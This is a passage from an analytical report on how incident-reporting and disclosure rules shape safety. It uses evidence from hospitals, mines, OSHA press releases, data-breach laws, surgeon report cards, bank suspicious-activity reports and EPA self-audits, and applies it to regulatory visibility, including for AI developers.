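A hospital can do on a small scale what the American investigators did nationally. Suppose it reviews the records of 200 patients chosen at random and finds 50 harm events, seven of which staff had reported. From the records alone, it can estimate that its patients suffer about 25 harm events per 100 stays. With the reports, it can also estimate that staff report 14% of harm events, though with only 50 events the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%.

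Record review takes a lot of work, and reviewers can find only what somebody wrote down, so they will overlook most near misses. National samples also contain too few events per hospital to rank hospitals. The 293 events in the 2012 study came from 189 hospitals, an average of fewer than two each.

Software could make searching records for harm less work. A report from the Betsy Lehman Center (2025), a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, proposes a state pilot of automated monitoring, in which programs search electronic records for signs of harm in near real time. This could improve measurement because a program can apply the same criteria in every hospital and does not depend on staff deciding to file reports. However, it can detect only harm that leaves a recognisable pattern in the data, and clinicians have to check its alarms.

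Even a complete count of harm needs a denominator, the number of people exposed to the danger. If the second hospital in the example had treated 4,000 patients rather than 1,000, its 200 harm events would be 5 per 100 patients, half the rate of the first. For a medical device, the denominator is the number of patients who have one, which the reports don't show. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial that calls for active surveillance of devices using data from routine care, with the FDA's reports as a supplement. Routine records can show how many patients had the device and how many of them were harmed.

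Hospitals can be compared fairly only if they agree on what counts as harm. Some hospitals in the 2025 study required staff to record only events that led to serious injury or death. HHS OIG recommended that two federal health agencies align definitions of harm and create a common classification. Both agencies agreed, but HHS OIG still lists the recommendation as unimplemented. The next updates are due in October 2026 and February 2027.

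### What a single report can reveal

Defenders of reporting can accept all of this and reply that the purpose of reporting is to reveal hazards, not to count them. One report about the holding pattern at Gipper was enough to expose the conflicting charts, however many other pilots had noticed and said nothing. For medicines, *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* points out that voluntary reports can reveal rare and unexpected reactions that clinical trials missed, and that many warnings begin with one clinician who thinks an event might matter.

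A reporting system that misses most harm will probably still receive some report of a common hazard, though perhaps only after many people have been hurt. If staff report each event with probability *c*, independently of the others, the chance that they report at least one of *n* similar events is 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ. If *c* is 14%, the chance is 53% after five events and 95% after twenty. If *c* is 6%, as the median in Hazell and Shakir's review implies, it takes about 50 events to reach 95%.

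Repeated events do not give a hazard independent chances of being reported if staff fail to report each one for the same reason. Staff who regard catheter infections as a normal part of hospital life will report almost none of them, so further infections do little to expose the problem. The hazards most likely to stay hidden are therefore the ones everybody has got used to.

Somebody also has to act on the report. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy after five. In the follow-up, hospitals had looked into 17 of the 48 recorded events that investigators had enough information about, and had made improvements after 11. When hospitals did not investigate, they said nobody could have prevented the harm, they already knew the cause and had dealt with it, or it was a known complication. Staff had much the same reasons for not recording events.

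### Has reporting made hospital care safer?

Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies in *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* They found some evidence that hospitals changed procedures or working conditions because of reports, but little evidence that patient outcomes improved as a result. They also did not find strong evidence that reporting worked better than other ways of detecting errors.

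That does not show that reporting fails. Serious harm of any one kind is rare in a single hospital, so improvements are hard to detect, and hospitals that adopt reporting often make other changes at the same time. Evaluators also cannot measure success by the number of reports, because staff report more when they trust a scheme.

Newer studies give little reason to judge reporting systems more favourably. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that heavy workloads, blame, and a lack of feedback discouraged staff from reporting. In the United States, a 2005 law set up Patient Safety Organizations, which pool reports from hospitals and advise them on what to change. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the programme had fallen short in spreading learning and improvement nationally.

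In October 2008, 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients came to harm, compared with 25% in October 2018. Hospitals recorded a much larger share of the harm in 2018 than in 2008, but their patients were only slightly safer, if at all. There is no comparison group, so harm might have risen without reporting.

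## Incentives: how having to report can make firms manage risk better

Reporting could make hospitals and firms safer even if nobody learned anything from the reports, as when the prospect of bad publicity leads a manager to take potassium chloride off the shelf. Researchers have tested this idea on mines, factories, building sites, retailers and heart surgeons. Their results vary widely and seem to depend largely on who checks the facts and who can act on them.

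### When safety pays

The argument has three premises:

- The firm knows its risk, or can find out, and is able to reduce it.
- The report reaches somebody who can reward or punish the firm and wants to.
- Reducing the risk costs the firm less than hiding it or bearing the consequences of a report.

Suppose a mining company could spend $100,000 a year on better roof supports, which would cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from 10% to 5%. An accident costs the company $1 million in repairs, compensation and lost output. The supports would save it $50,000 a year on average (5% of $1 million), so a company that cares only about money would not buy them. Much of the harm falls on the miners and their families, and the company does not count it.

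Now suppose the company must report accidents, and that a report would cost it another $3 million in fines and lost contracts. An accident would then cost $4 million in all, and the supports would save $200,000 a year. In general, the company pays for a safety measure if:

cost of the measure < fall in the chance of an accident × (direct loss + loss caused by the report)

A duty to report affects only the last term. If customers, investors and officials ignore the report, that term is zero and the company behaves as before. The cost of hiding the accident also limits the term. If the company could hide it for $500,000, including the risk of getting caught, an accident would cost at most $1.5 million and the supports would save only $75,000. The company would leave the roof as it was and hide any accident from the authority.

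### Who can act on a report

A firm's customers can take their business elsewhere, its investors can sell their shares, and victims can sue. An authority can fine the firm or close the site. Customers can put pressure on the firm only if the report is published and they understand it, whereas an authority can impose a fine for something the public never hears about.

Reporting can also affect managers directly. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* that top managers of American listed companies certify their financial reports every quarter. If those reports include the safety record, somebody who controls the budget has to sign off on it each time. A common format also makes it easier to compare the firm with its peers. For example, a manager whose mines have twice the injury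 rate of a competitor's can't easily blame the difference on the dangers of mining.

Managers may also feel ashamed, but that depends on the audience. Christensen and colleagues cite research on Russian companies, which were more likely to reform their governance after the British and American press covered their abuses. Coverage of the same abuses in the Russian press had no such effect.

### Mines that had to repeat public records

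In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks and financial markets. The clause required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, to include serious safety violations, proposed fines and deaths at their American mines in their financial reports. If inspectors issued an "imminent danger order", which signals an especially serious hazard, the company had to announce it within four business days.

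All of this information was already public. The mine safety regulator had published inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But few people visited the site, and it often listed a mine under the name of a subsidiary that was hard to connect with its parent. An investor in Berkshire Hathaway, for example, might not have known that the company owned mines. Researchers can therefore use the law to separate the effect of showing information to more people from the effect of producing it.

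Christensen and colleagues compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines from 2002 to 2013. Like the airline study of near misses, theirs measured each mine against its own past. After the law took effect, citations for safety violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% at the registered companies' mines relative to the others, and injuries per hour worked fell by 13%. These mines had averaged 1.45 injuries per 200,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people, so the fall amounts to about one fewer injury a year for every 500 miners. They counted only injuries that killed or permanently disabled someone or kept them off work for at least a week, because companies find those hard to conceal.

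The researchers checked several other explanations. Minor citations fell along with serious ones, which suggests that inspectors were not recording serious violations as minor to spare listed companies from disclosing them. Listed and private companies also responded in the same way to an earlier law that followed a mining disaster in 2006 and applied to every mine. This suggests that public anger after the later disaster did not put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones. Listed companies did not start selling more of their most dangerous mines to private owners either. Some other difference between listed and private companies after 2010 could still explain part of the result.

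As safety improved, coal output per hour worked fell by 7.1% at the registered companies' mines relative to the others. Christensen and colleagues estimate that this added labour costs equal to about 0.9% of revenue. The drop in output makes it more likely that the improvement was real, since a company that had only made its records look better would have had no reason to mine more slowly.

The evidence that investors caused the improvement is weaker. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% over the two days after a company announced an imminent danger order, though this could be due to chance. They fell by about 2% after a company's first announcement. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds also reduced their holdings more than twice as much after an announcement as when an order had appeared only on the regulator's website. But three-quarters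 of the companies never had to announce an order in the period studied. Investors could have influenced those companies only through the prospect of an announcement, and the data would also fit managers paying more attention to a record they had to sign.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety rules, has too few inspectors to deter most employers. In 2016 OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the workplaces they covered, and fines are usually small. In May 2009 OSHA told most of its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. About 1% of inspections reached that level. OSHA's director called the policy "regulation by shaming". The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications.

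Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the threshold as a natural experiment. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but is more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA did not publicize the threshold, so employers had little chance to negotiate their fines down to just below it, and the data show no sign that they did.

Johnson looked mainly at the neighbours of the fined workplace, meaning others in the same sector within 5 km. Johnson's 2017 draft sets out the calculation. Later inspections found 0.45 fewer violations per workplace if the neighbour's fine had been just above the threshold than if it had been just below. But regional offices did not follow the rule strictly, and crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. The effect of an actual press release is therefore larger:

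0.45 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations

Neighbours of employers just below the threshold averaged 2.36 violations, so this is a 73% fall. For comparison, earlier research found that an OSHA inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace itself by 28–48%.

Complaints and accidents often prompt inspections, and press releases might change how often complaints and accidents happen. Johnson therefore repeated the analysis with only the inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, and the result hardly changed. He found no effect at arbitrary thresholds where OSHA did not issue press releases, and none on nearby workplaces in other sectors.

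Serious accidents fell too. Over the following three years, groups of neighbouring workplaces had 47% fewer inspections (a drop of 0.13) triggered by a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers. Such accidents are rare, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but employers can't easily hide a death by improving their paperwork.

Johnson's best-known figure is that one press release improves compliance as much as 210 inspections. The 2017 draft put it at "at least 40". The number depends on how far the effect reaches. The draft's estimate covered only workplaces within 5 km, whereas the estimate of more than 200 in Johnson (2022), a set of slides also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, covered those up to 50 km away. The direction of the effect is more reliable than this ratio.

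Johnson concludes that employers improved compliance after the press releases because they feared costly responses from workers, who could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Compliance improved only where unions were strong, but there it improved even at workplaces without a union. If the releases had instead worked through awareness, by teaching employers what inspectors were looking for, employers should have corrected mainly the violations that the releases described. Other violations fell at least as much.

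Business customers may matter too. A flavouring manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after an OSHA press release, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. However, the effect may be weaker today. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) points out that unions have lost power and many local newspapers are struggling.

### Telling people about stolen data

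Between 2003 and 2018 every American state passed a law requiring organisations to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. Supporters hoped that the fear of losing customers would make firms invest in security.

Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested that fear on Home Depot, a home improvement chain from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. Home Depot seems to have been unaware of the theft for months before a journalist revealed it on 2 September, contrary to the premise that a firm knows its own risk.

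The breach affected every Home Depot store, so the researchers had no unaffected stores to use as a comparison. Instead, they compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, with 114 stores that were farther away. If customers were angry enough to leave, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost more of them. Debit card payments over 20 weeks showed no significant difference in sales or visits between the two groups.

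Hydari and colleagues suggest that breach disclosure laws may be ineffective, but one retailer is weak evidence for that. Their sales estimate is also imprecise. The usual margin of error includes a relative fall of about 16%, although the estimate for visits makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss any loss of customers that affected both groups of stores equally. Hydari and colleagues cite a study of another retailer that did find customers spent less through the sales channel that hackers had breached, but many moved to the retailer's other channel, and the effect faded over time.

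Home Depot warned investors about the cost of liabilities, lawsuits and repairs, but did not mention lost customers. Authorities and courts might therefore give firms a stronger incentive than shoppers do. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, could compare these channels because states adopted different provisions at different times. For each state that adopted a provision, he compared the rate of identity theft after adoption with the rate in a weighted mix of other states, chosen to match that state's past rates.

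| Provision | Estimated change in reports of identity theft |
|---|---|
| Firms must notify state regulators | about −10% |
| The duty also covers encrypted data | about −10% |
| Firms must notify the people affected, or victims can sue | about −3% to −5% |
| Firms must report even breaches they consider low-risk | about +5% |

Regulators can investigate a breach and recover money for consumers. The right to sue achieves less, perhaps because victims often struggle to prove in court that a particular breach caused the damage.

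But Kesari measured identity theft, which can fall without any firm improving its security. For example, people who learn that their data has been stolen can watch their accounts more closely. Kesari thinks provisions that help consumers protect themselves have the largest effects, while those meant to punish firms by damaging their reputations may be counterproductive. His figures also come from complaints to a federal agency, and victims who have received a notice may be more likely to complain. That could explain at least some of the 5% increase.

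Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler, in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, looked at the breaches themselves and found no decrease in their number or size after states passed these laws. This is evidence against the incentive argument, but as with hospital incident reports, the count may have stayed up because a larger share of breaches came to light. Neither study directly measured how well firms protected their data.

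### Surgeons who could choose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish report cards on hospitals and individual surgeons, showing death rates after coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. Patients could use them to choose a surgeon, and surgeons could see how they compared with their colleagues.

A surgeon can lower their published death rate by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients who each have a 1% risk of death and 20 who each have a 10% risk. On average, 2.8 of the 100 patients will die. If the surgeon replaces the 20 high-risk patients with low-risk ones, the average falls to one death per 100, even though the surgeon's skill hasn't changed.

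Both states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, which should have removed this temptation. But a surgeon who examines a patient may notice frailty or other risks that the adjustment leaves out, and refusing that patient still improves the surgeon's figures.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states, before and after the report cards appeared. They examined heart attack patients as well as those who had bypass surgery. Including the heart attack patients mattered because a patient whom a surgeon turned away is missing from the surgical figures but still counted among the heart attack patients.

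Dranove and colleagues found that the report cards led surgeons and hospitals to shift surgery towards healthier patients. The report cards also helped patients end up at hospitals better suited to their needs. On balance, however, treatment cost more and patients did worse, especially the sickest. The researchers limited this conclusion to the short run, and surgeons may have needed longer to improve their technique than to change which patients they accepted.

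Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) reached a more favourable verdict. They found that elderly heart attack patients in New York became more likely to have bypass surgery, and that deaths after the operation fell faster there than in the country as a whole. The increase in surgery is evidence against the idea that surgeons simply refused to operate. The fall in deaths is weaker evidence that care improved, because the death rate covers only patients who had surgery and would also fall if those patients were healthier to begin with. Dranove and Jin's later review of research on published quality ratings, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), includes examples of both real improvement and manipulation.

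### Better safety or better figures

The mining companies and the surgeons both had their figures published, but the surgeons had much more control over theirs. Government inspectors recorded the violations in the mines, and serious injuries were hard to hide. A mining company could have improved its record by selling its worst mines, but that is slower and more expensive than declining to operate on a patient. An incentive is therefore more likely to actually improve safety if someone independent establishes the facts and the firm can't easily choose which cases count.

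An independent check on the outcome also helps. Fewer citations could have meant only that mining companies had learned to satisfy inspectors, but injuries fell as well. In the heart surgery study, researchers followed everyone who might have needed an operation. If they had looked only at published death rates, they could have mistaken the selection of patients for better care.

Even accurate figures change a firm's behavior little unless the audience has some power over the firm. Home Depot's customers mostly kept shopping there even though a competitor was nearby, while workers in areas with strong unions could make bad publicity expensive. The firm also needs an affordable way to become safer. The mines could do so by slowing down, which would lose them about 0.9% of revenue. A firm that knows of no affordable option may respond to pressure by [hiding accidents or not looking for them](#).

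Nearly all of this evidence is about public disclosure, and much of it is about violations that inspectors had already found. When a firm reports confidentially to a regulator, it faces no pressure from customers, investors or workers over the report. The only remaining incentives are what the regulator might do and the attention of the managers who have to sign the report. The duty to notify state regulators of data breaches comes closest to a test of confidential reporting, but firms usually had to tell the affected people as well. None of these studies tested whether requiring a firm to report its own near misses confidentially to an authority makes it safer.

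## When reporting rules reward silence, ignorance or too many reports

A firm that expects trouble from a report can take more care, as the mining companies did, but it may find it cheaper to hide what happened, or to avoid looking for dangers so that it has nothing to report. If it fears a penalty for leaving something out, it can report so much that nobody finds the cases that matter. Economists have modelled all of these responses. The remedies partly conflict, because a heavier penalty for failing to report makes firms less likely to hide incidents but more likely to report too much.

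### Why silence should give a firm away

In theory, customers might not need a reporting law. Suppose five firms sell similar heaters. The safest firm's heaters cause no injuries, while the others' cause injuries that cost the average customer $10, $20, $30 and $40. Each firm knows its own figure and can prove it, but customers know only the range.

If every firm keeps quiet, customers assume each firm's figure is the average, $20. The two safest firms lose sales because of that assumption, so they publish their figures. The other three average $30, so the firm at $20 gains by publishing too. That leaves two firms with an average of $35, and the one at $30 publishes. The last firm can keep quiet, but customers now know it sells the most dangerous heater.

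Economists call this unravelling. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) traces it to a 1981 model by Grossman in which every firm knows the quality of its product. The paper shows that unravelling can stop early if some firms don't know their own risk.

Suppose there are ten heater firms, two at each level of risk, and only one of each pair has tested its product. Customers can't tell an untested firm from one that is hiding a bad result. The tested firms at $0, $10 and $20 publish their figures. The seven silent firms then average about $24, so the tested firms at $30 and $40 do better by staying silent, because they look as safe as the untested firms. The untested firms lose out, since customers put their risk at about $24 when it averages $20.

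Unravelling also depends on customers noticing that a firm is silent and drawing the right conclusion. Few investors visited the mine safety regulator's website, even when violations were posted there. The right conclusion is even harder to draw about accidents and near misses, because a firm that has had none is also silent and can't easily prove that it has had none.

### The price of owning up

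A law can require firms to report, but a firm may still keep quiet if it thinks nobody will find out. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when somebody who has caused harm will admit it to the authorities:

penalty after reporting ≤ chance of detection × penalty if caught

If the authority detects 10% of violations and the fine is $10 million, a firm that stays silent pays $1 million on average. The firm reports itself only if the penalty after reporting is no more than $1 million.

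A $1 million penalty for self-reporting does not weaken deterrence, at least for a firm that cares only about average cost. The firm pays $1 million for certain instead of running a 10% risk of paying $10 million. The authority also needs fewer inspections. Suppose it oversees 100 firms and 20 have broken the rules. Without self-reporting, it has to inspect ten firms to give each a 10% chance of inspection. If the 20 offenders come forward, it needs to inspect only eight of the other 80.

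The discount for reporting must be large when detection is unlikely. With a 10% chance of detection, the authority has to take 90% off the fine, but with an 80% chance, 20% is enough. Kaplow and Shavell thought actual discounts were often too small. An authority can also raise the penalty for concealment. If the fine for firms that hide a violation rose to $30 million, the firm in the example would accept a penalty of up to $3 million for reporting. American law does this for releases of hazardous substances by punishing failure to report with fines or imprisonment, on top of any penalty for the release itself.

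Even a well-chosen discount will not lead everyone to report. Kaplow and Shavell point out that some people underestimate the chance or size of a penalty, and others know that their violation is unusually hard to detect. A firm may also not know it has broken a rule, for example because it does not realise that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance.

The fine may be only part of what a report costs the firm. Suppose the firm would also lose $2 million in sales if the public learned of the violation, whoever revealed it. Silence now costs an average of $1.2 million (10% of $12 million), while reporting costs $2 million even if the authority waives the whole fine, so the firm stays silent. Publicity helped to make mines safer when inspectors had already found the violations, but it can discourage a firm from reporting a violation that only it knows about. If the report is confidential,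 the firm avoids the lost sales.

Many near misses leave nothing for an inspector to find, so the chance of detection is close to zero, and people will report them only if the penalty they face after reporting is also close to zero. This helps explain why the FAA waives the penalty, rather than just reducing it, for pilots who report to NASA.

### Testing less to have less to disclose

The firm in Kaplow and Shavell's model usually knows what it has done. Polinsky and Shavell consider a firm that does not yet know how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out. If the firm must disclose whatever it learns, it may decide not to investigate the danger.

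Suppose a new product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The firm will earn $64,000 if customers know it is safe, $16,000 if they know it is dangerous, and $36,000 if they know that nobody has tested it. If the law requires disclosure, a firm that tests will therefore earn $40,000 on average before paying for the test, only $4,000 more than if it had not tested.

Now suppose firms may keep their test results secret. A third of firms find testing too expensive, and another third test and get a bad result. Half of the silent firms have therefore not tested, and the other half are hiding a bad result. Customers are wary of them all, and a silent firm earns $25,000.

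| Rule | Average earnings with a test | Earnings without a test | Most the firm would pay for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm must disclose the result | $40,000 | $36,000 | $4,000 |
| The firm may keep it secret | $44,500 | $25,000 | $19,500 |

If the test costs $10,000, the firm will run it only if it is allowed to hide a bad result. A duty to disclose makes testing less attractive because the firm can no longer keep quiet about a danger it finds, and because customers stop suspecting firms that haven't tested of hiding one.

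If the test costs $10,000, customers learn nothing about this product under the duty. Without the duty, they learn the result only if the product is safe. If the test cost $3,000, the firm would run it under either rule, and customers would be better informed with the duty. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, but they found no simple way to tell when each one is.

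Requiring firms to run the test as well as disclose the result would work if the authority knew which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples of rules that covered only part of the danger. Bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and did not have to test how long the brake cables lasted. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not longer, and did not have to test whether the smoke was toxic. A firm that suspects a danger the rules omit still has a reason not to investigate it.

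The same problem could arise with AI, as Kolt and colleagues concede. If the law requires developers to report the results of safety evaluations but does not specify any evaluations, a developer can shorten its report by running fewer.

Liability for injuries can reduce a firm's incentive to avoid testing, depending on the rule. If the firm must compensate customers for all harm, whether or not it was careless, customers have less reason to worry about the danger, and the firm wants to know how many injuries to expect when it sets its price. If it must pay only when it was careless, a firm that takes the care the law requires pays nothing. Customers still bear the risk, so the incentive to avoid testing remains.

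The model probably exaggerates the problem for faults that are easy to fix. It assumes the firm chooses its precautions before it tests, so a bad result can only reduce sales. Real firms also test to fix faults before anyone is hurt, and they still have that incentive when they must disclose the results. The model fits better when a firm can do little about what it finds except withdraw the product. Polinsky and Shavell do not measure how much testing firms give up in practice.

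### Banks that report too much

Money laundering means moving money to conceal its criminal origin or to pay for crime. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, but criminals avoid this by splitting large sums into smaller deposits. Since 1996, banks have therefore also had to file a suspicious activity report on anything they find suspicious. The authorities deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not learn exactly what to avoid. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a government agency that forwards them to investigators.

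A bank that fails to report a money launderer risks a large fine; AmSouth Bank had to pay $50 million for failing to file reports. Banks pay no fine for reporting an innocent customer, although the customer may suffer. Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, was the subject of one false report.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows how this one-sided penalty can lead to defensive reporting, in which banks file reports mainly to protect themselves. Each extra report makes the others less informative. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering. Its staff monitor them and flag 90 of those 100, but they also flag 990 innocent transfers, leaving 8,920 unflagged, including ten by launderers. Each report costs the bank $50, and the authorities uncover 5% of unreported laundering.

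The bank compares the $50 with the average fine that it risks by not reporting an unflagged transfer:

(10 ÷ 8,920) × 5% × fine

With a fine of $500,000, this comes to about $28, so the bank reports only the 1,080 transfers its staff flagged. With a fine of $2 million, it comes to about $112, and the bank reports all 10,000.

If investigators have time to follow up 100 reports, they will find about eight launderers when the bank reports just the transfers it has flagged. If the bank reports every transfer, they will find only one, no more than they would find by picking transfers at random without any reports.

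The bank still needs some threat of a fine, because otherwise it would not pay staff to monitor transfers. Takáts (2006), an earlier draft of the article, therefore predicts that prosecutions will rise with the size of the fine up to a point and then fall back to where they started. Stricter enforcement can also make a bank report too much, even if the fine stays the same. If the authorities uncovered 10% of unreported laundering instead of 5%, a $500,000 fine would cost the bank an average of $56 for each unflagged transfer it did not report, so it would report them all. Takáts concludes that fines should come down when laundering becomes more harmful and the authorities pursue it harder.

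The United States increased penalties for failing to file reports after the attacks of 11 September 2001. FinCEN's penalties rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. In 2005 FinCEN complained that financial institutions increasingly thought they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

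FinCEN's complaint is direct evidence of defensive reporting, but the prosecution figures are less conclusive. Prosecutions began to fall before FinCEN issued its first penalties of this kind, although other fines were already rising in the late 1990s. The figures also cover only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out cases where reports helped to convict someone of a worse crime. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities after 2001.

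Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks does not always produce useless reports. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that some pressure improves reporting. The Italian banks may not have reached the point where more pressure does harm.

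Takáts suggests lower fines, or a period in which supervisors promise not to fine banks that report well. He also proposes charging banks a fee for each report, which the authorities could pay back to the industry as a whole. In the example, a $100 fee would raise the cost of a report to $150. Even with a $2 million fine, the bank would then stop reporting unflagged transfers. It would still report flagged ones, because not reporting one would cost it more than $8,000 on average.

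A fee would be a poor idea for hospitals that already report too little. A heavy fine also seems easier to justify for a firm that hides an accident it knows about than for a bank that misjudges a customer. Kaplow and Shavell want the highest possible penalty for concealment, but the offenders in their basic model know what they did, whereas Takáts's bank can never be certain about its customers. Combining a vague definition with a heavy fine encourages defensive reports.

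### What happened when polluters could report themselves

A safe harbour is a legal promise to waive or reduce the penalty for a firm that reports in good faith. It should make firms less inclined to stay silent and can make them more willing to look for problems. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, explain that firms can audit themselves more cheaply and effectively than regulators can, but may not do so because they fear the findings will be used against them.

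In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced a safe harbour called the Audit Policy. According to Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, the policy removes or reduces civil penalties for violations that a facility finds through a documented self-audit, discloses, and corrects within 60 days.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators treated disclosure as a sign of a responsible firm and moved inspectors elsewhere. Toffel and Short thought the improvement justified this lighter treatment.

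An earlier draft, Toffel and Short (2008), reports more qualified findings. It covers facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. On average, facilities that joined the Audit Policy had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But Toffel and Short found strong evidence of this only at facilities with a clean compliance record, and none at facilities with a history of problems.

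The policy may therefore have helped good facilities improve without changing the bad ones. Managers who were already planning improvements may also have been more willing to sign up, as with the railways that volunteered for C3RS. Toffel and Short reviewed earlier studies of self-regulation, most of which found little measurable improvement. They expected the Audit Policy to work better than most voluntary schemes because admitting a violation hurts a firm. A regulator learns almost nothing from a firm's code of conduct, since any firm can adopt one.

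Inspectors still mattered. *Virtue or Else*, an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports Short's conclusion that self-policing improves compliance only under certain conditions, and that watching firms works better than warning them. Kaplow and Shavell's condition suggests why. If a firm sees no chance that anyone will discover its violation, even a small penalty or cost is enough to stop it from reporting.

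The policy may not have uncovered much serious pollution. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that firms disclosed with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor. They were more likely to involve reporting requirements, such as missing paperwork, and less likely to involve emissions.

The cost of correcting a violation could explain this pattern. Suppose a factory needs a $5 million filter to stop an illegal emission, the fine is $10 million, and the chance of detection is 10%. If the factory reports the emission, it pays no fine but has to buy the filter. If it stays silent, it pays an average of $1.5 million (10% of the $15 million for the fine and filter), so even a complete waiver of the fine doesn't make reporting worthwhile. A missing form costs almost nothing to correct, so the factory loses little by reporting it.

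The comparison can't rule out a kinder explanation, that firms conscientious enough to audit themselves have few serious violations to disclose. Even if that is true, a large number of disclosures would not prove that the EPA's policy had uncovered much serious pollution.

### Do safe harbours protect careless firms?

Firms could exploit a safe harbour as railway managers feared their workers would exploit C3RS. Suppose a factory can save $600,000 by putting off maintenance, which will lead to a violation. The factory does the maintenance if it would have to pay $1 million after reporting the violation, but if it would pay nothing, it can keep the $600,000 and report the violation later. The EPA's 60-day limit makes this less attractive because the factory has to correct the problem soon after disclosing it, though it still keeps what it saved in the meantime.

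Lighter inspection could be an even more valuable reward. A factory might disclose missing forms in the hope that inspectors won't check its chimney. Toffel and Short's draft is somewhat reassuring, since regulators did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of facilities with poor records. But a facility may have a clean record only because nobody has caught its violations, and regulators would then trust a firm they should inspect.

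A safe harbour can exclude the worst cases, as the FAA's waiver for pilots does. An authority can also reduce a penalty without waiving it. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the best penalty for a firm that reports itself equals the expected penalty for staying silent, which was $1 million in the first example. A full waiver is more lenient than necessary, unless reporting has other costs for the firm.

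To set the penalty at that level, the authority has to know what share of violations it detects, but its records contain only the ones it found or heard about. If it overestimates that share, it will set the penalty for reporting too high, and firms that stay silent will look just like firms with nothing to report. Inspecting a random sample of firms would help it estimate how much it misses, as reviews of patients' records did for hospitals.

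## Regulatory visibility: what authorities see and whether they can act on it

Regulatory visibility means that an authority has timely information that is good enough to decide and act on. Random inspections can help it estimate how many violations go unreported, but they don't help it use the reports it receives. A large database of reports doesn't guarantee visibility either. For example, the FAA had records of thousands of close encounters between helicopters and airliners near Reagan National Airport in Washington before two aircraft collided there in January 2025.

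Visibility differs from public transparency. A hedge fund can tell a regulator in confidence how much it has borrowed, while a public database may contain warnings that the regulator overlooks. An authority can also get visibility through inspections, where inspectors choose where to look, whereas a report contains only what the firm noticed and decided to include. Enforcement comes later, if at all, because an authority can often deal with a danger without punishing anyone.

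### What authorities do with reports

Authorities use reports in at least five ways:

- They respond to emergencies. A supervisor who hears about a failed payment system the same morning can warn other banks and arrange for late payments to go through.
- They look for patterns that no single firm can see. Ten banks may each report a short outage, but only someone who reads all ten reports will notice that the same software supplier caused them.
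- They set priorities, for example by sending a small team of inspectors to the firms or products with the most worrying reports.
- They write rules. Without good information, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), regulators may pick the wrong target, choose a remedy that doesn't work, or do harm that they did not intend.
- They bring cases, as when investigators use banks' suspicious activity reports to find money launderers.

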